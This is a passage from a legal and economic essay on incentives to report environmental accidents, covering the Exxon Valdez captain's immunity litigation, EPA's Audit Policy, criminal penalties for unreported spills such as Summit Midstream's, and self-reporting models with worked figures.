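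The argument about purpose is the better of the two. Hazelwood's lawyer conceded that if the captain had reported the grounding first and the oil five minutes later, the first message might well have counted as an independent source. A rule that depends on whether he sent one message or two would reward a captain for waiting until he could report everything at once. A more sensible test is what a useful spill report has to contain, though even that might not help a captain who reported a grounding before he knew of any leak.

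### Whether the Coast Guard would have found the ship

The state's other argument was inevitable discovery, the doctrine that courts may admit otherwise barred evidence if the authorities would have found it lawfully anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court had adopted it in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). Police in that case violated a murder suspect's right to counsel and got him to lead them to a child's body. A search party was already working toward the body's location, so the Court allowed the evidence about the body.

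Before the tanker called, Bruce Blandford, the watchman at the Coast Guard's traffic center, was wondering why he hadn't heard from it. He testified that without the call he would have tried the radio and then the radar. When he checked the radar after the call, the ship was visible beside the buoy that marks the reef. Another tanker, the Chevron California, was inbound and would have passed within two or three miles by 3:00 a.m. Johnstone found that the Coast Guard would have discovered the grounding by 12:45 a.m., about twenty minutes after the call, and that the same investigators would have boarded at about the same time as they did.

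Somebody would obviously have noticed a loaded tanker on a reef even if no one had reported it. The appeal courts disagreed about whether this mattered once the law had promised immunity for reporting.

The Alaska Court of Appeals held that the immunity had no exception for evidence the state would have found anyway. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police from breaking the law, and exclusion deters little if the police would have obtained the evidence lawfully. But nobody broke the law by listening to Hazelwood's report. Courts exclude evidence derived from an immunized report to keep the promise the government made in exchange for it. The judges compared immunity to a contract, and thought the state should not be able to back out because the promise turned out to have been unnecessary. They also expected an exception to discourage prompt reporting, especially of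 spills so large that the person responsible could predict the state would claim it would have found out anyway. Finally, Congress had written no such exception, and they doubted that a state court could add one to a federal statute.

The Alaska Supreme Court reversed this part of the decision by three votes to one. The suspect in *Nix* had also argued, unsuccessfully, that deterring the police was irrelevant because the right to counsel exists to keep trials fair. The Alaska majority took from *Nix* the principle that excluding evidence should not leave prosecutors worse off than they would otherwise be. Without an exception, it said, the state would be worse off than if the immunity statute did not exist. As for the concern that an exception would discourage reports, Congress had not relied on immunity alone to encourage them, since it had also made it a crime not to report.

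Justice Compton dissented from this part of the ruling. He wrote that when police violate the right to counsel, the wrong is complete before any trial, and a court must choose a remedy. He argued that a violation of the privilege against self-incrimination happens at the trial itself, when prosecutors use what they compelled the defendant to say, so excluding that evidence prevents the violation. He also observed that searchers were already looking for the body in *Nix*, whereas nobody was looking for a grounded tanker until Hazelwood called.

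The Court of Appeals had the better reading of the statute. The majority was right that Hazelwood's reading would deprive the state of evidence it could have had without the statute, but Congress was free to accept that loss. The clause already gave more protection than the Constitution required, since it covered companies too. It also barred derived evidence outright, and the state had effectively conceded that its evidence was derived. The majority replied that Congress had used standard immunity language, which courts should read in light of the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions. But Congress first wrote the clause in 1970, fourteen years before *Nix*.

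Compton's constitutional argument is less secure because it assumes that Hazelwood had a privilege against making the report. When the case returned to the Alaska Court of Appeals, the judges saw "substantial doubt" about whether he did, since tanker captains work in a heavily regulated and licensed trade (*Hazelwood v. State*, 1996). If he had no such privilege, he could rely only on the promise in the statute.

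The majority was more convincing about incentives. A captain on a reef in a busy shipping channel gains almost nothing by staying silent and risks a second conviction. Johnstone had also said that the likelihood of discovery should itself push people to report. Probably few captains would try to hide a spill of eleven million gallons, but they might delay or say less. A captain who expects the Coast Guard within the hour could spend that hour trying to reach a lawyer and then give only his position, and an hour matters a great deal in a large spill. The courts' only evidence of how captains behave was an affidavit from Hazelwood himself, who had an obvious interest in its contents.

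### What the exception let in

In 1996 the Alaska Court of Appeals had to apply the exception it had refused to recognize, and it required proof based on searches already under way or routines already in place when Hazelwood called. It did not accept officials' later beliefs about what they would have done, because prosecutors could almost always find a witness to say that the evidence would have turned up.

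Most of the state's case passed this test. Tracking the tanker was Blandford's job, and the court accepted that he would have found it by some routine method. Much of the evidence would have survived a delay. The prosecutor had pointed out in 1989 that the ship's papers would still be on board days later, and that the crew would still remember what they saw.

The court excluded the results of Hazelwood's blood and urine tests, and the investigators' testimony that his breath smelled of alcohol, because this evidence would soon have disappeared. No procedure required Blandford to call the ship by 12:45, so the state could not prove when investigators would have arrived. The Coast Guard medic who drew the blood was already at the airport when they located him, less than an hour before his flight. Hazelwood himself had told them that there were urine kits on board. The prosecutor had conceded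 that a later boarding party would probably have missed the smell of alcohol, because a state trooper who spoke to Hazelwood at 8:30 had not noticed it.

The court also excluded what Hazelwood had told investigators. To use those statements, the state would have had to prove that investigators would have asked the same questions anyway and that he would have given the same answers. But he believed he was immune when he spoke, and people tend to say less when they fear prosecution.

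### How the case ended

By 1996 immunity no longer decided the outcome. In March 1990 the jury had acquitted Hazelwood of everything except negligent discharge of oil, a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of ninety days in jail. The appeals court found that the remaining evidence was enough to support that charge, but it ordered a new trial because Johnstone had told the jury that ordinary negligence was enough to convict. The appeals judges thought a crime of this kind required a gross departure from reasonable care.

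The Alaska Supreme Court reversed the court of appeals again in *State v. Hazelwood* (1997). It held that the state may punish ordinary negligence where society can reasonably expect the threat of punishment to make people more careful. Compton, by then chief justice, dissented again, arguing that ordinary carelessness should not normally lead to imprisonment. The legislature had already changed the offense in 1990. The offense now requires criminal negligence, but a spill of 10,000 barrels or more is a felony.

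In the last ruling, *Hazelwood v. State* (1998), the Alaska Court of Appeals held that it was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt that the jury had received evidence the 1996 decision would have kept out, including the tape of the radio call. Hazelwood had also told an Exxon employee that the accident was his fault and that he should have been on the bridge, so his statements to officials added little. His actions before the grounding were mostly undisputed, and the jury had acquitted him of operating the ship while intoxicated. The conviction stood, with 1,000 hours of community work and $50,000 in restitution.

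Even the narrowest use immunity covers the words of the report, yet prosecutors had used Hazelwood's words as evidence and the conviction still stood. The immunity clause did not cover his other losses. A decade after the spill, according to The Seattle Times' *Exxon Valdez Captain* (1999), he still held a valid captain's license, but no shipping company would risk the publicity of hiring him.

### What a reporter can expect

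Where courts accept inevitable discovery, derivative-use immunity protects least after a large, visible accident and most after one that could have stayed hidden. Suppose the supervisor at the leaking solvent tank relies on the Superfund clause, which still bars derived evidence. The waterworks would have run its morning test anyway, but the test could not have shown which plant was responsible, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that they would have found the cracked valve. The immunity is less likely to keep out the maintenance log. If a state inspector was due to review the plant's records the following month, the missed inspection would probably have come to light without the call. The supervisor's own answers to investigators would be the hardest evidence for prosecutors to get admitted.

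This pattern makes some sense as policy, because the government learns most from a report when it was unlikely to find out otherwise. The chance of discovery also directly affects the decision to report, whatever the immunity. When an unreleased AI model misbehaves in a developer's internal test, the incident is usually much more like the hidden leak than the tanker on the reef, so derivative-use immunity could be quite valuable to the engineers who report it.

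But nobody deciding whether to call can be certain of the protection. Hazelwood's immunity claim failed before the trial judge in 1989, succeeded in 1992, and failed again in 1993. The 1996 ruling depended on details such as a medic's flight time, which no captain could have known. Alaska's view of the federal statute also does not bind federal courts. Two federal appeals courts had applied inevitable discovery to immunized statements by then, but in both cases investigators were at work before anyone granted immunity. Neither court explained why the exception should apply.

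The 1990 amendment has made most of this argument unnecessary for oil spills, since the clause would no longer exclude the smell of alcohol or the blood test. The dispute over inevitable discovery still matters for the Superfund clause and for any new law that bars derived evidence.

### The risk of shielding the culpable

Wide immunity can also protect people who deserve punishment. If the 1992 decision had stood, the state would have had to drop the only charge on which it won a conviction. The judges acknowledged that this would be "a bitter pill" for many Alaskans. Under their reasoning, a reckless captain would have had the same immunity as an unlucky one if he reported the spill promptly and truthfully.

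Hazelwood's lawyer replied that American prosecutors give immunity to drug dealers and contract killers every day when they value the information more than a conviction, and that Congress had made the same calculation for oil spills. The comparison is imperfect because a prosecutor usually knows something about a witness before offering immunity, and can refuse it to the person most to blame. The spill clause gave the same terms to every person in charge who reported, before anyone had looked into what they had done.

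In theory, the state can still convict a culpable reporter with independent evidence, but the prosecutor in Hazelwood's case said that in practice it starts "with one foot in a bucket". To be safe, the state would have to separate the people responding to the report from those building the criminal case, starting on the first day, when officials are busy with the emergency. Alaska took three weeks to set up this separation, even with hundreds of miles of oiled coast and national attention. For a small spill, a prosecutor would probably drop the case. The amendment that *Immunity Through Reporting Oil Spills* proposed would also have helped Hazelwood, since nobody had found his ship before he called.

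The objection is strongest for disasters like this one. When Hazelwood surrendered, prosecutors recommended bail of $25,000, but the court set it at $1 million. An appeal reduced it to $25,000. Public demand for punishment is likely to be greatest after large accidents, which the government would usually have discovered anyway. An exception for inevitable discovery is therefore easier to defend as policy than as a reading of the old clause. Lawmakers who want one should write it into the statute, so that people know about it before they have to report, and limit it to searches or routine checks in place before the report.

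## Penalty reductions under the EPA Audit Policy

EPA's Audit Policy lowers fines, whereas the immunity that Hazelwood claimed limits what prosecutors may show a jury. The agency issued the policy in December 1995 and revised it in April 2000. It matters most to companies, because Congress took away their immunity under the Clean Water Act in 1990.

The protection is less secure than an immunity clause because Congress never enacted it. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which contains the current text, describes the policy as guidance that the agency may depart from in any given case or revise without public notice. Nobody can enforce it against the government in court, so a company that EPA turns down cannot argue, as Hazelwood did for years, that the government is breaking a promise in a statute. The policy also applies only to settlements, so a company that contests its fine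 at a hearing cannot rely on it. Some companies wanted EPA to turn the policy into a regulation, which they thought would be more predictable. EPA declined, partly because a policy is much easier to amend.

The policy also does not keep evidence out of a case. Since 1986, EPA has not routinely asked companies for their audit reports, and it promises not to use such a report to start an investigation. But if it has an independent reason to suspect a violation, it may ask for anything relevant. It publishes its settlements and generally releases the related documents, so a neighbor who wants to sue can read them. The policy does help companies facing lawsuits in one way, by not requiring them to admit a violation. EPA (2021) accepts a disclosure that a company "may have" broken the law. This works a little like a non-admission clause, which states that making a report does not concede fault.

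### What a company still pays

According to EPA, a civil penalty under the environmental laws generally has two parts. The economic benefit part is what the company gained by breaking the law, for instance by delaying a required purchase. The gravity-based part reflects how serious the violation was. EPA waives the entire gravity-based part if the company meets all nine of the policy's conditions, and 75% of it if the company meets all but the first, which requires discovering the violation through an audit or a similar system. In both cases, the company must still pay the economic benefit part.

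Suppose that a year before the leak at the invented chemical plant, the company's voluntary audit finds that the solvent tank lacks a legally required containment wall. The company has saved $60,000 by not building and maintaining the wall. EPA would normally seek that amount plus a gravity-based penalty of $200,000, for a total of $260,000.

| How the company stands | Gravity-based part | Economic benefit | Total |
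|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all nine conditions | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Meets all but systematic discovery | $50,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Misses any other condition | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |

The second row would apply if a foreman had noticed the missing wall by chance and the company had no audit program. The third would apply if a manager had held the auditor's report for a month before anyone told EPA. Under the policy, that company would pay as much as one that said nothing until an inspector arrived, although EPA may still give it some credit for good faith under other penalty rules.

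In general, a company with an economic benefit of B and a gravity-based penalty of G pays B + (1 − r)G, where r, the share of G that is waived, is 1, 0.75 or 0. The percentage saved therefore depends heavily on how large G is relative to B. If the two figures in the example were reversed, with $200,000 saved and a gravity-based penalty of $60,000, even waiving the whole gravity-based penalty would cut the bill by only 23%.

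EPA gives two reasons for still collecting the economic benefit. A company that delays spending on compliance should expect to pay interest, as people do when they pay their taxes late. Collecting the gain also protects law-abiding competitors from being undercut. Both reasons are sound, but collecting the gain means the policy offers the least to companies that saved the most by breaking the law, which may also have the most to disclose. EPA can also waive the economic benefit if it is insignificant, and it usually does not collect very small sums.

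### The promise about prosecution

EPA will also not recommend that the Justice Department prosecute a company that meets conditions two to nine, provided the company acted in good faith and adopts a systematic way of preventing a repeat. This promise does not apply where senior managers knew of the violation or deliberately ignored it, or where the company's management habitually hid or condoned violations. The Justice Department still makes its own decision about whether to prosecute. Even before the policy, the risk of prosecution for a company that audited itself seems to have been small. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) records that the agency had never recommended prosecuting a company over violations that the company found in an audit and disclosed before an investigation began.

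Even when EPA spares a company, it reserves the right to recommend that prosecutors charge any culpable manager or employee. A company that discloses a possible crime must also give investigators all the documents they request and access to all its employees. In the tank example, the company could earn leniency partly by handing over the maintenance log that incriminates the night supervisor. By contrast, the Clean Water Act's remaining immunity protects the supervisor but not the company.

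### The nine conditions

The company has to show that it meets each of these:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. The law did not require the monitoring, sampling or audit that revealed the violation.
3. It disclosed the violation to EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline.
4. It did so before a government inspection or information request, a citizen's lawsuit or complaint, a whistleblower's report, or imminent discovery by a regulator.
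5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no possible imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment, and did not breach an order or consent agreement.
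9. It cooperated with EPA.

The fourth condition resembles the inevitable-discovery exception that divided Alaska's courts. EPA sees little reason to reward a company for information the government was about to get anyway. But EPA published this limit in advance, and the company bears the burden of proof, whereas in Alaska the government did. The reference to whistleblowers gives managers another reason to report quickly, because the company can lose its whole reduction if an employee goes to EPA first.

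EPA applies the bar on repeat violations leniently. A company that finds the same violation at dozens of plants in a single audit can disclose them together without this counting as a pattern of violations. Between 1995 and 2020, EPA found a disqualifying corporate pattern in less than one percent of cases.

### Why a dangerous release rarely qualifies

Most of these conditions suit a company that finds a missing wall or an overdue form, but conditions two, three and eight are difficult for a company that has just had an accident.

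A discovery does not count as voluntary if it came from a check that the law requires. EPA's examples include emissions detected by a mandatory monitor and water pollution found in sampling that a discharge permit requires. The condition concerns only how the company found the violation, so a duty to report the violation does not disqualify it. EPA settled on this in 1995 after commenters pointed out that so many violations are reportable that excluding them would leave little incentive. The supervisor's discovery of the leaking tank was probably voluntary if the smell of solvent led to it, but probably not if it happened during a round of checks that the plant's permit required.

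This rule keeps companies from earning credit for work they had to do anyway. But the more closely the law requires a company to monitor a hazard, the less relief the company can get for what it finds. If an AI incident regime copied this rule and also required developers to test for dangerous behavior, it would deny relief for most of what the tests revealed.

The 1995 policy allowed ten days to disclose a violation, and EPA extended this to 21 days in 2000. The period begins when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a supervisor's knowledge counts as the company's. The 21 days are mostly irrelevant for a hazardous release, because shorter legal deadlines take precedence. EPA gives the example of the Superfund law, which requires such a release to be reported immediately.

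The emergency call does not count as a disclosure under the policy either. Since December 2015, companies have had to submit ordinary civil disclosures through eDisclosure, an online system. EPA encourages companies to contact it in other ways, especially when there may be a threat to health, but gives no Audit Policy credit for doing so. The plant therefore has to phone the National Response Center and file online, naming the exact legal provisions it may have broken. The policy's wording is unclear on whether the online filing must be immediate too.

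Even a plant that does all this on time may fail the eighth condition. A release does not automatically disqualify a company, since many releases do no serious harm. But besides violations that cause serious harm, the condition excludes those that "may have presented" an imminent and substantial endangerment, which could easily describe solvent drifting toward a town's water intake. The company could still lose its claim to a reduction even if the supervisor's call lets the town shut the intake in time to prevent injury.

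EPA has seldom used the exclusion for serious harm or endangerment. It had never used it before the 2000 revision. By the end of 2020, nearly 28,000 facilities had made disclosures, and EPA had refused relief on this ground in fewer than a dozen cases. One involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death.

The refusal rate is below one in 2,000 probably because few companies that report dangerous accidents apply, rather than because EPA is generous with them. Over half of the disclosures in 2018 came under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), and much of what that law requires is paperwork about the chemicals a plant stores. EPA's handling of those disclosures provides little evidence of how it would treat a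 plant that poisoned a river. A lawyer advising that plant would have to assume that EPA would apply the exclusion as written.

A company that fails the eighth condition may still get some reduction. EPA can recognize good faith under its separate penalty policies for particular statutes, even where a violation caused serious harm. But the company cannot count on a fixed percentage when it decides whether to report.

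One argument for the exclusion is that a fixed discount for disasters would weaken the incentive to prevent them, and the public would probably not accept it. EPA also designed the policy to get companies to look for hidden violations, and companies already face penalties for failing to report a release. But the exclusion removes the discount in the cases where an hour's delay in warning others does the most damage.

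### Late and missing release reports

The policy can do more for a company that discovers an old failure to report. Suppose an auditor finds in June that a small leak in February exceeded the reportable quantity and that nobody reported it. The company must report the leak at once, and it can disclose the earlier failure to report as a separate violation. It may then qualify for the 75% reduction or the full waiver, unless that failure caused serious harm or an imminent and substantial endangerment.

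EPA is more cautious with failures to report a chemical release than with other reporting violations. Under EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015), the online system sorts disclosures into two categories. Category 1 covers most EPCRA reporting violations, provided the company meets all the conditions. Once the company certifies that it has corrected the problem, the system automatically issues a notice that closes the matter without a civil penalty, and EPA spot-checks the results. Category 1 excludes failures to report a chemical release, whether the Superfund law or EPCRA required the report.

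These failures go into Category 2 instead, along with violations of all the other environmental statutes. For Category 2 filings, the system sends only an acknowledgement letter. EPA screens the filing for crimes and imminent hazards but decides whether the company deserves a reduction only "if and when" it considers enforcement. Many companies may therefore never get a decision. EPA considers the letter valuable because it can serve as evidence of good faith, but the company still risks penalties for as long as the government can bring a case.

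EPA said it limited Category 1 to violations that it had long experience settling and whose correction it could easily confirm. An inspector can check whether a missing inventory form has since arrived, but it is harder to establish months later how much solvent escaped, when somebody first knew, and whether a prompt call would have made a difference. This caution is reasonable, but it gives people who missed a release report less certainty than people who forgot an annual form.

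Someone who files more than 21 days after discovering a violation automatically gets a letter of ineligibility. EPA still encourages late filers to upload an explanation, which its staff would consider when setting a penalty. So a late disclosure has some value, but the filer cannot know how much.

### How companies use the policy

EPA began work on the policy in May 1994, when its administrator asked whether companies needed more encouragement to disclose what their audits found. It issued an interim version in April 1995 and received over 300 responses. The interim version promised reductions of "up to" 75% to companies that met "most" of the conditions. After requests for more predictability, EPA replaced this with a fixed 75% reduction for companies that met all the conditions except the first.

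By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Those totals later rose to more than 10,000 entities and nearly 28,000 facilities, according to National Law Review. Annual use seems to have changed little in recent years. In 2018, Winston & Strawn reported about 545 online disclosures a year. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 538 disclosures or new-owner audit agreements in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities. The two annual figures are not strictly comparable because the second includes the agreements with new owners. EPA concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year, or about four for every disclosure or agreement.

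New owners have had better terms since August 2008, when EPA issued an interim policy to give companies a "clean start" at plants they had just bought. To qualify, the buyer must not have run the plant or been able to prevent the violation before the sale, and the violation must have begun under the previous owner. EPA forgives any money saved by the violation before the sale and, if the buyer fixes the problem promptly, any benefit from delaying capital spending. The buyer pays only for the running costs it has avoided since the purchase. Suppose a new owner finds the missing containment wall, and $5,000 of the $60,000 saving is maintenance avoided since the purchase. If the owner meets the conditions, its bill falls to $5,000.

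The rules on discovery and harm are also looser for buyers. A buyer can get credit for some violations that mandatory monitoring would have revealed, if it finds and discloses them before the first check is due. It can also get relief for a violation that caused serious harm, as long as the violation began before the sale and led to no death, evacuation or comparable catastrophe. This leniency does little to weaken deterrence because the buyer did not cause the problem. EPA may still pursue the seller, who gets no reduction from the buyer's disclosure.

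Under the Trump administration, EPA has promoted self-reporting more strongly. In *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, told civil enforcement staff to seek the quickest and cheapest route to compliance and to encourage companies to "find and fix" their own violations. The memo did not change the Audit Policy's nine conditions. A footnote says that an emergency with significant harm to health and the environment may still call for immediate formal enforcement, so the new approach offers little additional benefit to a company with a dangerous leak.

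The memo could even make the discount less attractive. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, describe an approach that relies less on formal enforcement, and a company that doesn't expect a fine gains little from a promise to reduce it. Accounts differ on how far enforcement has fallen. EPA's 2026 report cites the highest number of concluded civil cases in nine years, but former officials credit the Biden administration for those results, and environmental groups found a historic downturn, according to Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA touts enforcement, ex-staffers credit Biden*.

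JD Supra's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation* urges companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while EPA keeps its current compliance-first approach, since the terms may not last. It adds that state law may give them similar protection from penalties.

### State laws that go further

Some states protect self-policing by statute, which binds their regulators in a way that EPA's policy does not. Immunity laws prevent the state from collecting some or all of the penalty for a violation. This is immunity from a fine, not use immunity. Privilege laws keep the audit itself secret, so neither regulators nor people harmed by the violation can obtain it.

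EPA firmly opposes both immunity and privilege laws. It argues that immunity laws prevent states from matching penalties to the seriousness of a violation, as federal law requires. It says privilege laws hide evidence of wrongdoing, prevent states from investigating even the worst violations, and deny the public information about nearby hazards. EPA also considers the laws unnecessary because its own policy rewards disclosure without secrecy. It noted in 2000 that federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for environmental audits in government investigations.

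The objection to privilege is the stronger of the two. As EPA points out, a privileged audit may contain the cause of a violation, the extent of the harm and the steps needed to correct it. A crew responding to a river spill would need the same facts. Use immunity is better here because officials can read the report and act on it at once, and only its later use in criminal court is restricted.

EPA's case against immunity from fines is weaker, since EPA itself waives the gravity-based penalty when a company meets its conditions. It mainly objects to blanket immunities that cover crimes, serious harm, repeated violations or profits from breaking the law. A legislature could exclude all of these from a statutory immunity. EPA would then mainly lose its discretion to refuse a waiver, and companies would gain the certainty that some of them asked for in 2000.

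State protection also applies only to liability under state law. EPA generally defers to a state's decision to reduce a penalty if the state's policy meets the minimum standards for running a federal program. But it reserves the right to bring its own case over serious threats, crimes, repeated violations or unfair profits. A company that wants to settle a federal claim has to disclose the violation to EPA, even if the state has already forgiven it.

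## Penalties for silence and how large they must be

A reduced fine gives a company little reason to report a violation it expects nobody to find. Federal law therefore also makes it a crime not to report a hazardous release. Economists have calculated how large the penalty for silence must be to make reporting the cheaper choice. If a release does expensive damage and is easy to hide, the penalty may have to be several times the cost of the damage.

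### What the law threatens

Under the Clean Water Act, the maximum sentence for failing to report a spill is five years in prison. Before 1990 it was one year. A first conviction for the spill itself carries a lower maximum, so the supervisor at the leaking tank could get a longer sentence for failing to report the leak than for allowing it.

A company can be fined for failing to report, but it cannot be imprisoned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Plea Agreement* (2021) with Summit Midstream Partners, a pipeline company, gives the maximum fine for a company's failure to report as $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime.

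The Superfund law also makes failing to report a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison for a first conviction and five for a later one. Congress set these terms in 1986, replacing a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and extended the crime to knowingly reporting false or misleading information. A third statute, EPCRA, carries up to two years in prison, or five for a repeat offender, according to EPA. Failing to report a single solvent leak could violate all three statutes.

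In December 1980, the Superfund law gave the owners of existing waste sites 180 days to tell EPA about them. An owner who knowingly failed to do so risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and also lost every defense to liability and any limit on it. Losing those protections could cost far more than the fine, because liability grows with the clean-up bill. Similarly, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 removes the cap on liability for a responsible party that knew, or had reason to know, of an oil spill and didn't report it.

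### Knowing about a release, and reporting it "immediately"

Failing to report a release is a crime only if the person knew of the release. For the Superfund offense, EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation* lists "knowingly" among the things prosecutors must prove. Under EPCRA, they must also prove that the failure to report was willful, which is normally harder.

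Neither the Clean Water Act nor the Superfund law defines "immediately" in hours. Courts have rejected a 15-hour delay and Kennecott Copper's wait from Saturday to Monday, so companies have very little time to report once they have good reason to suspect a spill. But it is often unclear when a company first had good reason, especially if the signs reached different employees over several months, as happened at Summit Midstream.

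### The Summit Midstream spill

Summit ran a pipeline near Williston, North Dakota, that carried produced water, an oily and often toxic waste from drilling. It started the line without meters at both ends, so it couldn't compare how much went in with how much came out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pipeline Company to Pay $35 Million in Criminal Fines and Civil Penalties* describes what followed.

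On August 17, 2014, Summit's data showed a sharp drop in pressure, which meant the pipe had broken. In October the construction manager raised a concern about "extreme low pressure". An engineer replied "Not good" and suggested they consider shutting the line down, but Summit kept pumping. On November 4 the separate firm that ran the disposal well at the far end of the line told Summit that 115,000 barrels had gone missing in October. Summit didn't answer, and the firm followed up three times in December, by which point 4,900 barrels were disappearing every day. On January 6, 2015, a Summit employee walked the line and found the break.

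The leak had lasted 143 days and released 29 million gallons, or more than 700,000 barrels. It contaminated over 30 miles of streams that feed the Missouri River and was visible from space. The Justice Department believes it was the largest inland spill in history. Summit eventually reported a spill of 70,000 barrels over ten days, although its internal estimate was already ten times that amount. The company later admitted that its reports were "incomplete and misleading".

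Summit pleaded guilty to negligently causing the spill and to knowingly failing to report it immediately. The judge sentenced it to three years of probation and a $15 million criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pipeline Company Sentenced for Largest-Ever Inland Oil Spill*. Summit and a related company also owed a $20 million civil penalty, which brought the total to $35 million. That total excludes $1.25 million for damage to natural resources and a clean-up that had already cost over $50 million.

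Under the plea agreement, only $500,000 of the criminal fine was for the failure to report, while $14.5 million was for the negligent spill. For the spill, prosecutors went far beyond the ordinary maximum of $3,375,000 by using the rule that allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss. For the failure to report, they accepted the flat maximum. Perhaps they doubted that they could prove it had caused much loss, since nearly all the waste had escaped before anyone found the break.

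In the plea agreement, the charge of failing to report begins on January 6, the day the employee found the break, rather than in August or November. The agreement was negotiated and sets no precedent, and a company that learns of 115,000 missing barrels seems to have at least as much reason to suspect a spill as a supervisor who smells oil near a river. Prosecutors addressed the earlier months through the negligence charge, which covered Summit's failure to find and stop the leak after clear signs of one.

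### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived the basic rule for getting violators to come forward. Suppose that regulators have a chance p of catching a violator who keeps quiet, and that they then impose a sanction s. Silence costs the violator ps on average. If a violator who reports pays r for certain, reporting is worthwhile when

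r ≤ ps.

If the sanction is $50 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a company that stays silent will pay $10 million on average. It will therefore report if reporting costs $10 million or less.

Such a large discount does not weaken deterrence if the regulator sets r exactly equal to ps. Before it breaks the law, a company compares what it would gain with what it expects to pay, which is the smaller of r and ps. When the two are equal, the company expects to pay $10 million whether it plans to report or not, so the same companies break the law as before. A lower r would make violations cheaper, and with a higher r nobody would report.

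The government gains because it no longer has to inspect companies that report their own violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants break a rule and inspectors visit one plant in five, or 200 in total. If the 100 violators report themselves, inspectors need to visit only one in five of the other 900, or 180. Each plant that stays silent still faces the same chance of inspection, and the government saves 20 visits. This saving is modest, and it would be smaller if violations were rarer.

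A confession saves investigators much more work when officials already know of the harm and are looking for the culprit. If solvent turns up at the town's water intake, one plant's confession can spare investigators from searching all the others on the bank. In such cases, Kaplow and Shavell would make the discount depend on how much the investigators already know. A company with a 20% chance of being detected would get $40 million off a $50 million sanction, but only $10 million off once the evidence had raised that chance to 80%. The reductions in EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, stay fixed until discovery is imminent and then disappear.

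Kaplow and Shavell also found cases with no saving. For example, police who watch a road for speeding need just as many officers even if some drivers confess.

### What the rule assumes

The simplest version of the model makes several strong assumptions. Violators know what they have done and how likely regulators are to catch them, and they care only about the average cost, not the risk. Inspections always reveal the truth, the government can process reports and collect fines for free, and each violator is rich enough to pay for the harm.

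Some of these assumptions can be dropped without changing the result much. The rule still holds if a company can only make a spill more or less likely, as is usual with accidents. If companies dislike risk, reporting becomes more attractive, because it replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one. The cost of processing reports matters more, because under self-reporting the government has to deal with every violator, including those it would never have caught. Self-reporting may therefore not be worthwhile for trivial violations.

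The argument is stronger when the penalty for silence is prison. In the model, the threat of prison makes violators report, so the government doesn't have to imprison anyone who did wrong. But if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, the only people they punish for silence are innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed. Although real enforcement never separates the guilty from the innocent so completely, this is still a serious objection to very heavy penalties for silence, because they would make every mistaken conviction worse.

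A violator may also understate its violation, as Summit did when it reported a tenth of its spill. Kaplow and Shavell addressed this in a version of the model with several levels of harm. Suppose that a company worth $50 million would pay $10 million if it reported a large spill and $4 million if it reported a small one. It would save $6 million by reporting a large spill as small, but inspectors who caught the lie could take its remaining $46 million. To remove the gain from lying, inspectors must check about 13% of the companies that report small spills, since 6 divided by 46 is about 0.13. They must also check 20% of those that report nothing, but none of those that admit to a large spill. A regulator that accepted every report without checking would encourage companies to understate their spills.

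Other economists have added to the case for self-reporting. Malik (1993), working independently on accidental pollution, also found that it could achieve the same compliance at a lower cost. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) pointed out that a company that reports a spill can start cleaning it up at once, whereas one that hides it cleans up only if regulators catch it. Innes also showed that harsher penalties for silence let the government spend less on enforcement without losing deterrence. A 2001 sequel identified a further gain, which is that violators who report have no reason to spend money on concealment.

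Many violators say nothing, even though the theory seems to predict that they would report. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that some underestimate their chance of getting caught, some don't realize they have broken a rule, and some have good private reasons to think nobody will find out. They also thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small, even where punishment was far from certain.

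### Adding the cost of damages

Their rule leaves out claims by other parties, which are among the largest costs of a serious release. A regulator can waive its own fine but not the waterworks' claim against the plant. The following extension is only an illustration and uses invented figures.

Let L be the clean-up costs and damages that the company must pay if anyone traces the release to it. Reporting makes L certain. If the company says nothing, it pays only if regulators catch it, but it then owes the ordinary sanction s, the damages L and an extra penalty for silence, f. It will report if

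r + L ≤ p(s + L + f).

Rearranging gives the smallest penalty that works:

f = (r + L)/p − (s + L).

If this is negative, no penalty for silence is needed. Suppose the ordinary sanction is $50 million, the damages are $100 million, and the regulator forgives the whole fine for anyone who reports, so r is zero. Reporting then costs $100 million. With a 20% chance of detection and no penalty for silence, keeping quiet costs an average of 20% of $150 million, or $30 million. For silence to cost as much as reporting, the total owed if detected must rise to $500 million, so f must be at least $350 million. At an 80% chance of detection, silence already costs $120 million on average, so f can be zero.

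A prompt warning may also reduce the damage. If the town shuts its water intake in time, the plant might owe $60 million instead of $100 million. The penalty needed at a 20% chance of detection then falls to $150 million.

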